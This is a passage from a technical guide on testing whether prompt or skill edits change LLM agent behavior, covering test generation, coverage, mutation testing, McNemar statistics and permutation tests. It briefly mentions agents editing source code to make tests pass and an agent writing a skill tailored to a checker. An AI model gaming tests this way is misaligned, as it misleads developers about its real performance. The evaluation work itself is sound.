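A language model can write many of these inputs. Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues (2025), in *PromptPex*, built a tool that works from the text of the prompt. Their running example is a prompt that takes a sentence and one of its words, and returns only a tag for the word's part of speech. It returns "Unknown" if no tag fits and "CantAnswer" if the model can't tag the word. PromptPex goes through five steps:

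1. GPT-5 extracts an *input specification*, a description of what counts as a valid input. Here, that is a sentence and a single word from it.
2. It extracts *output rules*, constraints that someone could check by looking at the output. One rule is that the output contains only the tag, with no extra text.
3. It inverts each rule. The inverse of this one is that the output gives the tag along with the name of the part of speech.
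4. It writes tests for every rule and every inverse, keeping to the input specification. One inverse rule led to a test with the word "Play", which can be several parts of speech and might tempt a model to return more than one tag.
5. The tool runs the tests, and a judge model decides whether each output complies with the prompt.

Inverting the rules is useful because an ordinary rule tends to produce inputs on which the model behaves well, while an inverse rule produces valid inputs that push it toward a violation. Sharma and colleagues tried the tool on 22 prompts and four models, ranging from the very small llama3.2:1b to gpt-oss, the strongest. For a baseline, they asked the same GPT-5 directly for varied and challenging tests. PromptPex's tests led to more rule-breaking outputs than the baseline's on all four models, and tests from inverse rules exposed more violations than those from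 the original rules. The advantage over the baseline was clearest on gpt-oss, which is encouraging because a developer learns little about a strong model from easy tests.

On average, 89% of the extracted rules had a basis in the prompt, and the others tended to cover points the prompt left unspecified, such as whether a news classifier may return two categories. To check for missing rules, the researchers rebuilt each prompt from a task description plus the extracted rules and compared how often the original and rebuilt prompts failed. The agreement score was 96.8%, but two prompts can fail equally often on different inputs, so this is weak evidence that the rules were complete.

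PromptPex's judge is given the prompt and the output but not the input, so it can tell that an answer is a valid tag but not that it is the wrong tag for the word. This matters less for a behavioral diff, where a developer can compare the two versions' answers to the same test. A bigger limitation is that PromptPex handles only prompts with a single text input and no conversation. Microsoft has extended the approach to agents with Agent-Pex, which scored more than 5,000 agent traces for compliance. GitHub already offers a command based on PromptPex's steps, described in *Models CLI now auto-generates test cases and an evaluator* (2025).

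PromptPex links every test to a rule, so a developer can update the test suite rule by rule after editing a prompt. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could then remove tests for obsolete rules. That makes sense for later maintenance, but comparing the two versions requires those tests, because they show what deleting the rules did.

Generating a whole new test suite after each edit is a bad idea. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026), models wrote tests for programs before and after a change. Only 29.3% of the tests matched when the change altered what the program did, and 18.1% when it didn't. A generated test also may not exercise the edit. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a finding by Haratian and colleagues that generating tests from a code change rarely yields tests that capture the change.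 Both results concern ordinary code, but prompts are probably not much easier to generate tests for.

### How much of the text do the inputs exercise?

Programmers often measure what share of a program's lines their tests run. An agent may read every line of a skill but act on only a few, so counting the lines it reads would not be very useful. Tan and colleagues instead break a skill into constraints, each with a condition and a required behavior. For example, when the agent adds calculated values to a spreadsheet, it must use Excel formulas. A model proposes the constraints and people correct them.

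A judge model then reads each trajectory and gives every constraint one of three labels. The constraint is *not covered* if the agent never adds calculated values. It gets a *Pass* if the agent writes formulas, and a *Fail* if it calculates the values in Python and pastes them in. Both Pass and Fail count as covered, because in both cases the run tested the instruction:

$$\text{skill coverage}=\frac{\text{constraint–trajectory pairs labeled Pass or Fail}}{\text{all constraint–trajectory pairs}}$$

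Tan and colleagues applied this to SkillsBench, using 87 tasks and 202 skills with 4,283 constraints. They tested five combinations of agent and model, with three runs per task. Average coverage was between 38.7% and 45.5%. Task success was a poor guide to coverage. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 53% of the tasks and OpenHands with DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 33%, but both covered about 44% of the constraints. Still, successful runs covered 50% to 61% of the constraints, while failed runs covered 42% to 48%. (For two of the combinations, both figures must be above the overall average, so the study probably calculated the overall average differently.) The labels are fairly reliable. On 359 sampled cases, the judge agreed with human annotators about coverage 88.6% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 98% of the time.

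A benchmark made for the skill could therefore easily miss the edit. If a developer picked one of these constraints at random and changed it, a single run of the relevant task would probably never test it, and the expected result would be "no difference" whatever the edit did. Checking coverage of the edited lines is therefore more useful than checking coverage of the whole skill.

Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, address a related problem, in which a model writes a program from a prompt and someone needs to test the program. They ask which of the prompt's requirements each test relates to. Their measure uses the model's *surprise*, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to a text. If a test checks a certain requirement, then making the model pay more attention to that requirement should make the test less surprising. Let H(T | R₁, …,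 Rₙ) be the surprise at test *T* given all *n* requirements, and let Rᵢ⁺ mean that the researchers have boosted the model's attention to requirement *i*. The test covers that requirement if

$$H(T\mid R_1,\dots,R_i^{+},\dots,R_n)-H(T\mid R_1,\dots,R_n)<\tau$$

where τ is a threshold at or below zero, which the researchers tuned on a few examples. In practice they ask the model whether the test fits the requirements and measure its surprise at a "yes". Prompt coverage is the share of requirements that at least one test covers. The calculation needs access to the model's internals, so it works only with open-weight models.

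One of their examples is a function that averages the integers from *n* to *m*, rounds the result, converts it to binary, and returns −1 if *n* is greater than *m*. A faulty program might leave out the requirement to return −1. Two ordinary tests would execute every line of that program and miss the fault, because the program has no code for that case. Prompt coverage would show that no test relates to that requirement.

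To see whether this helps in practice, Tambon and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano add tests to suites that had missed a fault. It saw either the requirements that the suite didn't cover or the lines of code that the suite didn't execute:

| Faulty programs | Guided by uncovered code | Guided by uncovered requirements |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (88): fault triggered | 54 | 81 |
| HumanEval+: fault detected | 16 | 43 |
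| LiveCodeBench (68): fault triggered | 35 | 52 |
| LiveCodeBench: fault detected | 16 | 39 |

The improvement is large, but it was measured on short Python problems with clear requirements. A skill has vaguer instructions and no reference solution, so the method may work less well on skills.

### Would the suite notice a change?

The table also shows why high coverage isn't enough. The new tests guided by requirements made 81 of the 88 HumanEval+ programs behave differently from a correct program, but they detected only 43 of the faults. A test counted as detecting a fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one, so a test with the wrong expected answer could trigger a fault without detecting it.

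A behavioral diff can have the same problem. Input 1 in the release-notes suite covers "Run the tests first." as Tan and colleagues define coverage. But if the developer checks only whether CHANGELOG.md lists every pull request, the old and new versions may score the same. Coverage of the skill's text also can't reveal side effects that the text doesn't mention, such as an agent editing source code to make a test pass. And one covered case may miss a rare condition or interference from a second skill, which a later section discusses.

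A more direct check is to plant a change and see whether the suite catches it. Programmers call this *mutation testing*. In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), a coding agent writes faulty variants of a prompt, like those a careless developer might produce. A probe first checks whether each fault changes behavior, and 87% of the planned faults did. The *mutation score* is the share of behavior-changing variants that fail at least one test. If a variant passes every test, the suite doesn't test for that kind of failure.

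Harmless changes are also useful for testing the comparison. *AgentAssay* (2026) alters prompts by swapping a synonym, reordering instructions or dropping one, and expects a well-designed agent to behave much the same after the first two changes but differently after the third. The order of instructions can matter, but a comparison that flags every synonym and misses a deleted instruction isn't much use. For the release-notes skill, a developer could delete the line about listing merged pull requests and run the 12 inputs again. If the results look the same as before, the inputs or the scoring are inadequate, and finding no difference after the real edit shouldn't reassure anyone.

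### Growing the suite with the prompt

Developers usually think of new tests while they are editing, when they see the agent do something unexpected. Lee and Kahng built a system around this, which they call data-prompt co-evolution. It proposes inputs that the current prompt is likely to handle badly and runs the model on them. The developer marks each answer correct or incorrect and gives a short reason for the incorrect ones. The system then generates three similar inputs to check whether the reason applies more generally. It also suggests a revision to the prompt, runs the revised prompt on every test collected so far, and shows the old and new answers side by side.

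In a study, 16 university students each used this system to write one prompt for moderating online comments and a plain editor to write another, with up to ten minutes for each. They ended up with more tests when using the system (14.2 on average, against 7.9 with the editor), and a larger share of those tests exposed a failure (52% against 27%). The number of revisions was about the same. Afterward, the students labeled 20 real comments that they hadn't seen during editing, 8 of them borderline. The prompts written with the system matched these labels better, with an F1 score of 0.69 against 0.56 (1 is perfect agreement).

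The system also suggested wording for the prompts, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from better tests. A simulation with rule-based stand-ins for the users gives a partial answer. One round of the full process raised accuracy on held-out comments from 0.40 to 0.50, but only to 0.43 without the reasons and the similar inputs.

A growing test suite fills up with cases that earlier prompts got wrong, so scores on it tend to be lower than in everyday use. If the suite had 8 tests last week and has 14 today, a developer can't compare last week's score for the old version with today's score for the new one, so they have to run both versions on all 14.

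### Choosing tests for a particular edit

Twelve inputs are few enough to run after every edit, but a suite of 500 software tasks may be too expensive to run that often. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) runs only a sample of a large suite to try to find the parts where an edit has made the agent worse.

CASPER starts with the logs from a complete run of the old version. From each log, it calculates ten features of the agent's behavior, such as the share of turns spent on testing and how far the edits concentrate on one file. A search algorithm then groups the tests into *slices* of 5 to 19 tests, favoring slices whose tests have similar features and the same outcome under the old version. After an edit, CASPER runs one to four tests from each slice on the new version. A classifier trained on earlier changes predicts whether each slice got worse, got better or stayed the same,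 based on the difference in failures and the share of the slice that was sampled. CASPER then ranks the slices, putting predicted regressions first, with the largest shifts in behavior at the top.

The evaluation used two real prompt edits from the history of mini-swe-agent, a simple coding agent, with Devstral Small 2 as the model and the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified:

| | Submission edit | Command-format edit |
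|---|---|---|
| What changed | Renamed the command for submitting work and clarified when to use it | Replaced commands in a strict text format with tool calls |
| Success rate, old → new | 56.4% → 50.6% | 37.8% → 62.4% |
| Slices that got worse | 28 of 52 | 12 of 60 |
| Runs of the new version that CASPER needs | 52 to 208 | 60 to 240 |
| Ranking score, random order | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Ranking score, CASPER | 0.54 to 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.61 |
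| Regressed slices that the classifier recognized | 88% | 75% |

The ranking score is higher when the regressed slices appear earlier in the list. CASPER's order scored 34% to 49% higher than random order for the submission edit and 27% to 44% higher for the command-format edit. The command-format edit is a good reason to look at slices, since the overall success rate rose by almost 25 points while a fifth of the slices got worse.

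The savings are smaller than they look because CASPER still needs the full run of the old version, a set of earlier changes to train on, and features designed for the task, one of which compares the agent's edits with a known correct solution. Random order is also a weak baseline because it ignores the 52 or more runs that CASPER already requires. Sorting slices by the failures in those runs would be a fairer comparison. The classifier also failed to recognize 12% of the regressed slices for one edit and 25% for the other, so a developer who looks only at the top of the list could miss them.

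We also don't know how many of these regressions were real. Muse and colleagues count a slice as regressed if its failure rate rises at all, apparently based on one full run per version. But they built the slices so that nearly all the tests in each had the same outcome under the old version. A slice in which every test passed can only stay the same or get worse, and a second run of the unchanged prompt would probably fail a few of its tests by chance. Setting the temperature to 0, as they did, doesn't rule this out. Running the same version twice would show how many slices regress by chance. Until someone does that, CASPER seems reasonable for quick checks between edits, with a full run of both versions before release.

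## Does the new version succeed more often, and on which tasks?

The simplest behavioral diff compares success rates. A developer runs both versions on the same *n* tasks and checks each result. The *task-success delta* is the new version's success rate minus the old version's, and it is one case of the Δ from the first section.

The delta doesn't show which tasks changed. With one trial per version, every task falls into one of four groups:

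| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | Still passes | Regression |
| **Old version fails** | Recovery | Still fails |

If *R* is the number of recoveries and *G* the number of regressions, the net change is *R* − *G* and the *churn* is *R* + *G*:

$$\Delta=\frac{R-G}{n},\qquad R+G=|R-G|+2\min(R,G)$$

When an edit fixes one task and breaks another, the churn (the number of tasks whose outcome changed) rises by two, but the delta (the net change in success rate) stays the same. Mitra and Mahmud give the example of one edit that fixes two tasks and breaks none, and another that fixes ten and breaks eight. On a suite of 100 tasks, both raise the success rate by two points, but anyone who relied on the eight broken tasks would say the second edit made the agent worse.

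### Nine comparisons, task by task

Mitra and Mahmud built a tool that uses one model to edit another's prompt. They used GPT-5 to edit prompts for two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini. In each round, the tool showed GPT-5 which items in a working set the weaker model got right and wrong, and GPT-5 rewrote the prompt. From the second round on, the tool also showed GPT-5 which items its last rewrite had fixed or broken, in both the working set and a separate validation set. After at most three rounds, the tool returned one version, usually the one with the best validation score. Mitra and Mahmud then compared the original and returned prompts on test items withheld from GPT-5.

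The tasks came from five benchmarks. AIME is a mathematics competition. In PUPA, the model rewrites a private request so that it doesn't leak personal details. IFBench tests whether answers meet checkable constraints. In Hearsay, the model decides whether a statement counts as hearsay under US law. The MMLU questions are multiple-choice and cover six subjects, each with its own prompt. Mitra and Mahmud don't report the *p*-values in the last column, which are calculated from their counts using a test explained below.

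| Benchmark and model | Test items | Success rate, old → new | Recoveries | Regressions | Net | Churn | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, GPT-4.1 Mini | 30 | 53.3% → 50.0% | 3 | 4 | −1 | 7 | 1.00 |
| PUPA, GPT-4o-mini | 38 | 55.3% → 65.8% | 7 | 3 | +4 | 10 | 0.34 |
| PUPA, GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 44.7% → 71.1% | 10 | 0 | +10 | 10 | 0.002 |
| IFBench, GPT-4o-mini | 42 | 40.5% → 45.2% | 6 | 4 | +2 | 10 | 0.75 |
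| IFBench, GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 42.9% → 66.7% | 12 | 2 | +10 | 14 | 0.013 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 71.4% → 69.4% | 8 | 9 | −1 | 17 | 1.00 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 71.4% → 73.5% | 7 | 6 | +1 | 13 | 1.00 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 75.1% → 77.2% | 31 | 23 | +8 | 54 | 0.34 |
| MMLU, GPT-4.1 Mini | 393 | 81.0% → 83.3% | 17 | 8 | +9 | 25 | 0.11 |

In five of the nine rows, the churn is at least five times the net change. GPT-4o-mini's score on the Hearsay questions fell by one question, but the outcome changed on 17 of 49. From the success rates alone, the new prompt would appear to have done almost nothing.

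Some of this churn may be chance, since the main results come from one run per prompt with a single random seed. If a task passes with probability *s*, two runs of the same prompt disagree on it with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*). If an agent passes each task in a suite 90% of the time, the expected churn is 18% even without an edit. Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt in two cases. On IFBench with GPT-4o-mini, only one of 42 outcomes changed, compared with ten after the edit, so the edit probably caused most of the churn there, although it started from a different prompt. On AIME, the same model solved four of 30 problems the first time and three the second. They report no such check for Hearsay or MMLU, which have the highest churn counts, though it would have taken little compute.

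### Could the gain be luck?

McNemar's exact test answers this for paired outcomes. Suppose that an edit is no more likely to fix a task than to break one. Then each changed task is like a fair coin flip, and the two-sided *p*-value is the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed:

$$p=\min\left(1,\;2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(R,G)}\binom{R+G}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{R+G}\right)$$

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems. Both methods are right on 7 and wrong on 4, only the new method is right on 8, and only the old one is right on 1. The 11 problems on which the methods agree don't affect the *p*-value, and the other 9 are treated as fair coin flips. At most one of 9 flips comes up tails in 10 of the 512 possible sequences, and doubling that probability for a two-sided test gives *p* = 0.039.

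In the table above, 8 recoveries against 9 regressions is as even a split as 17 flips allow, so *p* is 1. The edit could still have done a lot of harm or a lot of good, because an approximate 95% interval for the delta runs from −18 to +14 points. The 12-to-2 split on IFBench gives *p* = 0.013, and the 10-to-0 split on PUPA gives 0.002. With nine tests, though, one or two low *p*-values may occur by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass, leaves only the PUPA result significant at the 5% level. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) made 23 comparisons, and after the correction even a *p*-value of 0.003 was borderline.

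Five recoveries and no regressions give *p* = 0.0625, so it takes at least six changes in the same direction to get below 0.05. With the 12-input suite for the release-notes skill, an improvement could be statistically significant only if at least six inputs recovered and at most two regressed, so the results of a suite that small are better read row by row.

The exact test is also more conservative than it needs to be. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact *p*-value. With seven changes one way and one the other, *p* is 0.070 on the exact test but 0.039 on the mid-p test. In the 9,595 scenarios they checked, with 10 to 100 pairs, the mid-p test's false positive rate never exceeded 5%. The weaker results here are still not significant on the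 mid-p test. For GPT-4.1 Mini on MMLU, *p* falls from 0.11 to 0.076.

### How many tasks does it take?

Let *c* be the share of tasks whose outcome changes and *d* the net gain as a share of all tasks. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the gain, the required number of tasks is roughly

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{c}+0.84\sqrt{c-d^2}}{d}\right)^2$$

Zarathu's *mcnemar 2 sided*, a page of statistical code, implements this formula, which R. J. Connor published in 1987. Suppose an edit makes 12.5% of tasks recover and 7.5% regress, so the outcome changes on 20% of tasks and the success rate rises by five points. Then *c* = 0.20, *d* = 0.05, and *n* = 626 tasks. About 78 of those tasks would recover and 47 would regress.

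| Net gain | Churn | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5% (no regressions) | 155 |
| 5 points | 10% | 312 |
| 5 points | 20% | 626 |
| 5 points | 30% | 940 |
| 10 points | 20% | 155 |
| 2 points | 20% | 3,923 |

Doubling the churn doubles the number of tasks needed, and halving the gain roughly quadruples it. The first row agrees closely with an exact calculation in *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), which found that 157 tasks are enough to detect a method that fixes 5% of tasks and breaks none. The study had 60 tasks per benchmark, so it would have detected such a method only about 7.9% of the time.

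These numbers already include the benefit of using the same tasks for both versions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that, across 40 paired comparisons from a public leaderboard, a formula for unpaired samples required a median of 2.15 times as many tasks as a paired formula. Pairing helps because tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. It should help even more with two versions of one prompt, which usually have more in common than two models do.

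Few teams have 626 test tasks for one skill, so for most edits, comparing success rates can detect a large improvement or a serious breakage. But a difference of a few points will stay uncertain unless repeated trials can reduce the noise.

### What repeated trials can and can't do

With *k* trials of each version on each task, the developer estimates two success rates per task, subtracts them and averages over tasks. The variance of the resulting delta is about

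$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\Delta)\approx\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2+\frac{v}{k}\right)$$

Here σ² measures how much the edit's true effect varies from task to task, and *v* measures the noise within a task. *v* is the average of *s*(1 − *s*) under the old version plus the same average under the new one. Repeating each task reduces only the *v* term.

Repeated trials help more when a task's outcome varies from run to run. If every task passes half the time and an edit raises each to 55%, detecting the improvement takes about 1,560 tasks with one trial per version or about 156 with ten, so repeats are as good as new tasks. If outcomes are instead perfectly repeatable, and the edit fixes 12.5% of tasks and breaks 7.5%, the developer needs about 626 tasks however many times each one runs. Real agents fall between these extremes, and a few repeats on a pilot suite will show roughly where.

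A common mistake is to treat 50 tasks with ten trials each as 500 tasks. Suppose an edit reliably fixes three of the 50 and doesn't change the rest. Counting trials gives 30 recoveries, no regressions and a *p*-value of about two in a billion, while counting tasks gives three recoveries, no regressions and *p* = 0.25. The trials do show that the edit fixes those three tasks, but three tasks are very little evidence about whether it will help on tasks outside the suite.

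A better method is to compute one difference per task and treat the task as the unit of analysis. The developer can randomly swap the version labels of whole tasks to see what differences chance produces, or resample whole tasks to get a confidence interval. Yang and Fan resample pairs of skills and projects. Zhang and Long shuffle trials within each task, which tests the narrower claim that the skill has no effect on these particular tasks.

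Finding out which tasks got worse takes many more trials. Zhang and Long estimate that three trials per condition on each of 18 agents can reliably detect a loss on one task only if it exceeds roughly 24 points, and that ten trials lower this threshold to about 13. A developer usually has one agent. With ten trials per version on a task it passes about half the time, the standard error of the difference in pass rate is 22 points.

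Regressions also look worse than they are when measured on the same trials used to find them. Zhang and Long split their recorded trials at random, used one part to find the cases where a skill seemed to hurt, and scored those cases again on the held-back trials. The average loss was 55.6 points in the first part and 6.9 in the held-back trials. The interval around the smaller number excludes zero, so some of the harm was real, but most of the apparent loss was due to chance in the trials used to select the cases. Choosing whichever condition had done better on each task appeared to gain 5.5 points on the full set of recorded trials but lost 1.7 points on held-back ones. A developer who sees a regression should rerun the task several times under both versions and judge the regression only by the new trials.

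### When an edit fits only its own examples

An edit can also do well on the tasks its author was looking at and badly on others. Across the 17 runs in which Mitra and Mahmud's tool returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation tasks and 5.2 on test tasks. The gap between the validation and test gains was small on MMLU (2.9 against 2.6 points) and large on the other benchmarks (15.0 against 8.9).

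For example, the Hearsay prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini originally described the task as "Decide whether the given statement is hearsay." GPT-5 replaced this with a six-step legal procedure, and validation accuracy rose from 76% to 96%, or five more correct answers out of 25. The new prompt produced only one more correct answer on the 49 test questions. The procedure is sensible and general, and a reviewer couldn't tell from its wording that it had hardly improved the score on new questions.

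Ten further runs with GPT-4o-mini had worse results. They all continued from the same first rewrite, and in half of them GPT-5 wasn't told which items its previous edit had fixed or broken. Validation accuracy rose by 4.8 points with that information and 2.4 without it, while test accuracy fell by 5.3 points with it and 5.7 without. The information reduced churn in the working set from 5.2 items per round to 3.1, so an editor can disturb fewer tasks without improving results on new ones.

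Part of the gap comes from wording that suits the examples, and part from picking the best of several versions on a small set, which favors versions that scored well by luck. The gap can appear without outright copying. GPT-5 was told not to reuse the scenarios it saw, and 16 of the 19 final prompts shared no eight-word sequence with the benchmark data. If the editor sees the test items, the score no longer shows how well the prompt handles new ones. In a separate run with an earlier version of the tool, the final prompt scored 73.4% when GPT-5 couldn't see the test items and 95.3% when it could.

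Skills can overfit in the same way. In *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026), agents wrote their own skills before attempting a task. These skills lowered the success rates of three agents by 8 to 12 points. The clearest exception was a web-page repair task, where the agent wrote a skill that named the faulty components and listed every page element the checker looks for. Claude Code passed the task with this skill and failed it with the human-written one, but the agent's skill would be no use on another page.

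If a developer looks at the failures on inputs that a colleague set aside and revises the prompt in response, those inputs become tuning examples, and the next comparison needs new held-out inputs.

### What an average hides

Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, three times with the tasks' skills and three times without. The average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points, and the gains varied just as much by domain:

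| Domain | Gain (points) | Success rate, without → with skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | +28.8 | 42.0% → 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content | +24.1 | 23.3% → 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | +18.9 | 29.5% → 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | +15.7 | 23.9% → 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | +14.2 | 19.1% → 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | +12.6 | 40.5% → 53.0% | 14 |
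| Software engineering | +11.6 | 37.6% → 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | +9.7 | 45.7% → 55.4% | 8 |

The average of 16.6 points is probably higher than ordinary use would show. Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter for quality, and reviewers rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. These choices are reasonable for a benchmark about skills, but they left a suite of tasks where skills were likely to help.

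Thirteen of the 87 tasks had a lower success rate with skills. After comparing trajectories, Li and colleagues suggest that the skills imposed a needlessly heavy procedure, replaced a better approach the agent would have chosen on its own, or led it to a tool it couldn't debug. These explanations are plausible, but the losses are small. Each task had 54 trials per condition, so the largest drop, 7.4 percentage points, means four fewer successes.

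Zhang and Long reanalyzed a somewhat different set of SkillsBench trials and found a significant gain on 30 of 83 tasks and a significant loss on none. One of the tasks that Li and colleagues list among the worst, a control problem called r2r-mpc-control, gained 14.3 points in one batch of runs and lost 9.7 in another with identical skill files, though the models and harnesses differed. The skill for another, mars-clouds-clustering, recommends a slow way of computing distances. Zhang and Long estimate that the full search would spend about 24 minutes on distances instead of 23 seconds. But agents ran out of time about as often without the skill (13 of 39 trials) as with it (16 of 41). The 13 tasks are worth inspecting more closely, but they are not known regressions.

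In Yang and Fan's web-development study, skills lowered the average success rate, but between 17% and 36% of skill–project pairs improved, depending on the model. The clearest losses, of 4.0 to 10.7 points, were on tasks that the benchmark labels easy. Yang and Fan suggest that agents normally recover from small mistakes on these tasks by trying something different on a second attempt, and that a skill that prescribes one structure makes them repeat the mistake. A skill's effect on one model hardly predicted its effect on another, with correlations between −0.08 and +0.12. Noise from running three trials per condition would push those correlations toward zero, so the true effects may be more similar across models than the correlations suggest.

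Newer models still benefit from the SkillsBench skills. A leaderboard from November, Vals AI's *SkillsBench* (2026), lists ten models with gains of 17.6 to 25.4 points. But two groups running the same benchmark can get quite different results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the OpenHands harness gained 21.2 points on the leaderboard and 13.6 in Li and colleagues' runs, where 9.8% of the model's trials ended without a score and counted as failures, which may explain part of the gap. A developer who took the old version's score from one group and the new version's from the other could mistake such a gap for the effect of an edit.

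### What the success rate can't show

A task's success rate can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a suite needs some tasks that the old version usually passes, where regressions can show up, and some that it often fails, where improvements can. In Zhang and Long's data, 60% of the combinations of task and agent never succeeded without the skill, so the skill couldn't make them worse. Another 14% always succeeded without it, so a single failure in three trials with the skill looked like a 33-point loss.

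Ceilings also distort comparisons between agents. Li and colleagues therefore report a *normalized gain*, the share of the remaining failures that the skills remove:

$$g=\frac{\text{new rate}-\text{old rate}}{1-\text{old rate}}$$

DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 23.2 percentage points from a base of 26.9%, and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness gained 19.7 from a base of 46.8%. GPT-5.5 had the larger normalized gain, 37.0% compared with 31.8%. The gain in percentage points is better for estimating how many more tasks will succeed, and the normalized gain is better for comparing agents that start from different levels.

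Pass-or-fail scoring also hides partial progress. In one SkillsBench trial, an agent passed seven of the eight checks on the earthquake task and still failed the task. If an edit had raised the agent from two passed checks to seven, the change in success rate would be zero.

The difference in success rate between versions also depends on what the checker reads. For a SkillsBench task on protein data, Zhang and Long made two copies of a spreadsheet with identical formulas in all 143 formula cells. The copy with stored results passed all six tests, and the copy without them passed only three, because the checker reads stored results and doesn't calculate the formulas. An edit that told the agent to save the results would turn a failure into a success, even though both files would show the same numbers in Excel.

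The opposite error, passing a bad run, is more worrying. A checker that reads only CHANGELOG.md would pass a run in which the agent also rewrote source code. The agent may also reach the same result by a very different route, which a later section on multi-step runs covers.

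## Can a statistical test tell whether the outputs have changed?

Yes, and the developer doesn't need to know which outputs are correct. The developer collects several outputs from each version on the same inputs and checks whether the two groups differ more than chance would explain. This is useful for tasks without a pass-or-fail checker, such as writing release notes, and it can reveal changes that don't affect the success rate. But the result depends heavily on how the developer measures similarity between outputs, and a statistically significant difference may be too small to matter.

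### From outputs to a p-value

The basic procedure, called a permutation test, has five steps:

1. Run each version several times on each input.
2. Turn every output into something a program can compare, such as an embedding, a word count or the name of the tool the agent chose.
3. For each input, compute a distance between the old outputs and the new ones, and average these distances over the inputs.
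4. Shuffle the labels "old" and "new" among the outputs for each input and compute the average distance again. Repeat this about 1,000 times.
5. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one.

If the edit did nothing, the labels are arbitrary, and the real labeling should look like any of the shuffled ones.

The shuffling has to stay within each input because different inputs lead to different outputs, whichever version is used. Suppose one input asks for release notes and another asks what a function does. If a developer shuffled all the outputs together, one group might get eight sets of release notes and the other only two. The mix of requests would then make the shuffled distances large, and the test could easily miss a real effect of the edit. If one version had more trials on some inputs than the other, the mix alone could produce a false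 alarm.

The test can't produce a low *p*-value from very few trials, even if the two versions behave very differently. With three trials per version on a single input, there are 20 ways to split the six outputs into two groups. Swapping the groups gives the same distance, so the *p*-value can't go below 2/20, or 0.1. With four trials per version, the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.03. Adding inputs lowers the minimum quickly, because the numbers of possible splits for each input multiply.

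### The kernel decides what counts as a difference

A common choice of distance is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). It uses a *kernel*, a function *k* that scores how similar two outputs are. Let *y* and *y′* be two independent outputs from the old version, and *z* and *z′* two from the new one:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

The distance is large when outputs resemble others from their own version more than they resemble outputs from the other version.

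*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses MMD to check whether companies that sell access to a language model are serving the model they advertise. The paper describes several kernels, which detect different changes. A kernel based on whether an answer passes a checker can detect only a change in accuracy. One that scores 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise can in principle detect any change, but long outputs almost never repeat exactly, so it needs an enormous number of samples. The paper mostly uses a *Hamming kernel*, which counts the positions where two texts have the same token.

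The Hamming kernel can miss changes because it depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose the old version answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and the new version answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. Each word appears half the time in each position under both versions, so the distance is zero even though the versions never give the same answer. The kernel can also make a small change look large. If an edit makes an agent start with "Sure!", every later token shifts position, so two otherwise identical answers may match at few positions.

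In simulations, Gao and colleagues compared models with versions that had lower numerical precision or a hidden watermark in their text. Each comparison used 25 prompts and an average of ten samples per prompt. The test detected the change in a median of 77.4% of attempts. When a model was compared with itself, the false alarm rate was 4% to 7%, close to the intended 5%. Detection rates varied widely, though. The test detected 8-bit storage of Llama-3 70B's weights every time, but it detected the same change in Llama-3.1 8B only 8% of the time, barely above the false alarm rate.

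The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some endpoints' outputs differed as much as if the provider had substituted a different model, but the size of the difference in outputs was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy on coding problems (R² = 0.39). In one case, a commercial endpoint and a 4-bit copy of the same model that the researchers ran themselves were both wrong more than 90% of the time, so their pass rates would look almost the same, but the endpoint wrote incorrect code and the copy wrote nonsense.

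### Comparing answers by meaning

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a test designed to ignore differences in phrasing. The test samples several answers to the original prompt and several to an altered one, and converts each answer into an embedding. It then collects two sets of similarity scores, one for pairs of original answers and one for pairs with one answer from each prompt. The effect size is the distance between these two sets, and shuffling the answers gives a *p*-value. The test shuffles whole answers rather than scores because scores that share an answer are correlated.

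One experiment tried this by adding instructions such as "Act as a doctor" to a healthcare question. Medical roles shouldn't change the answer much, while roles such as comedian or child probably should. With GPT-4, none of the four medical roles had a statistically significant effect, but two of the four other roles did.

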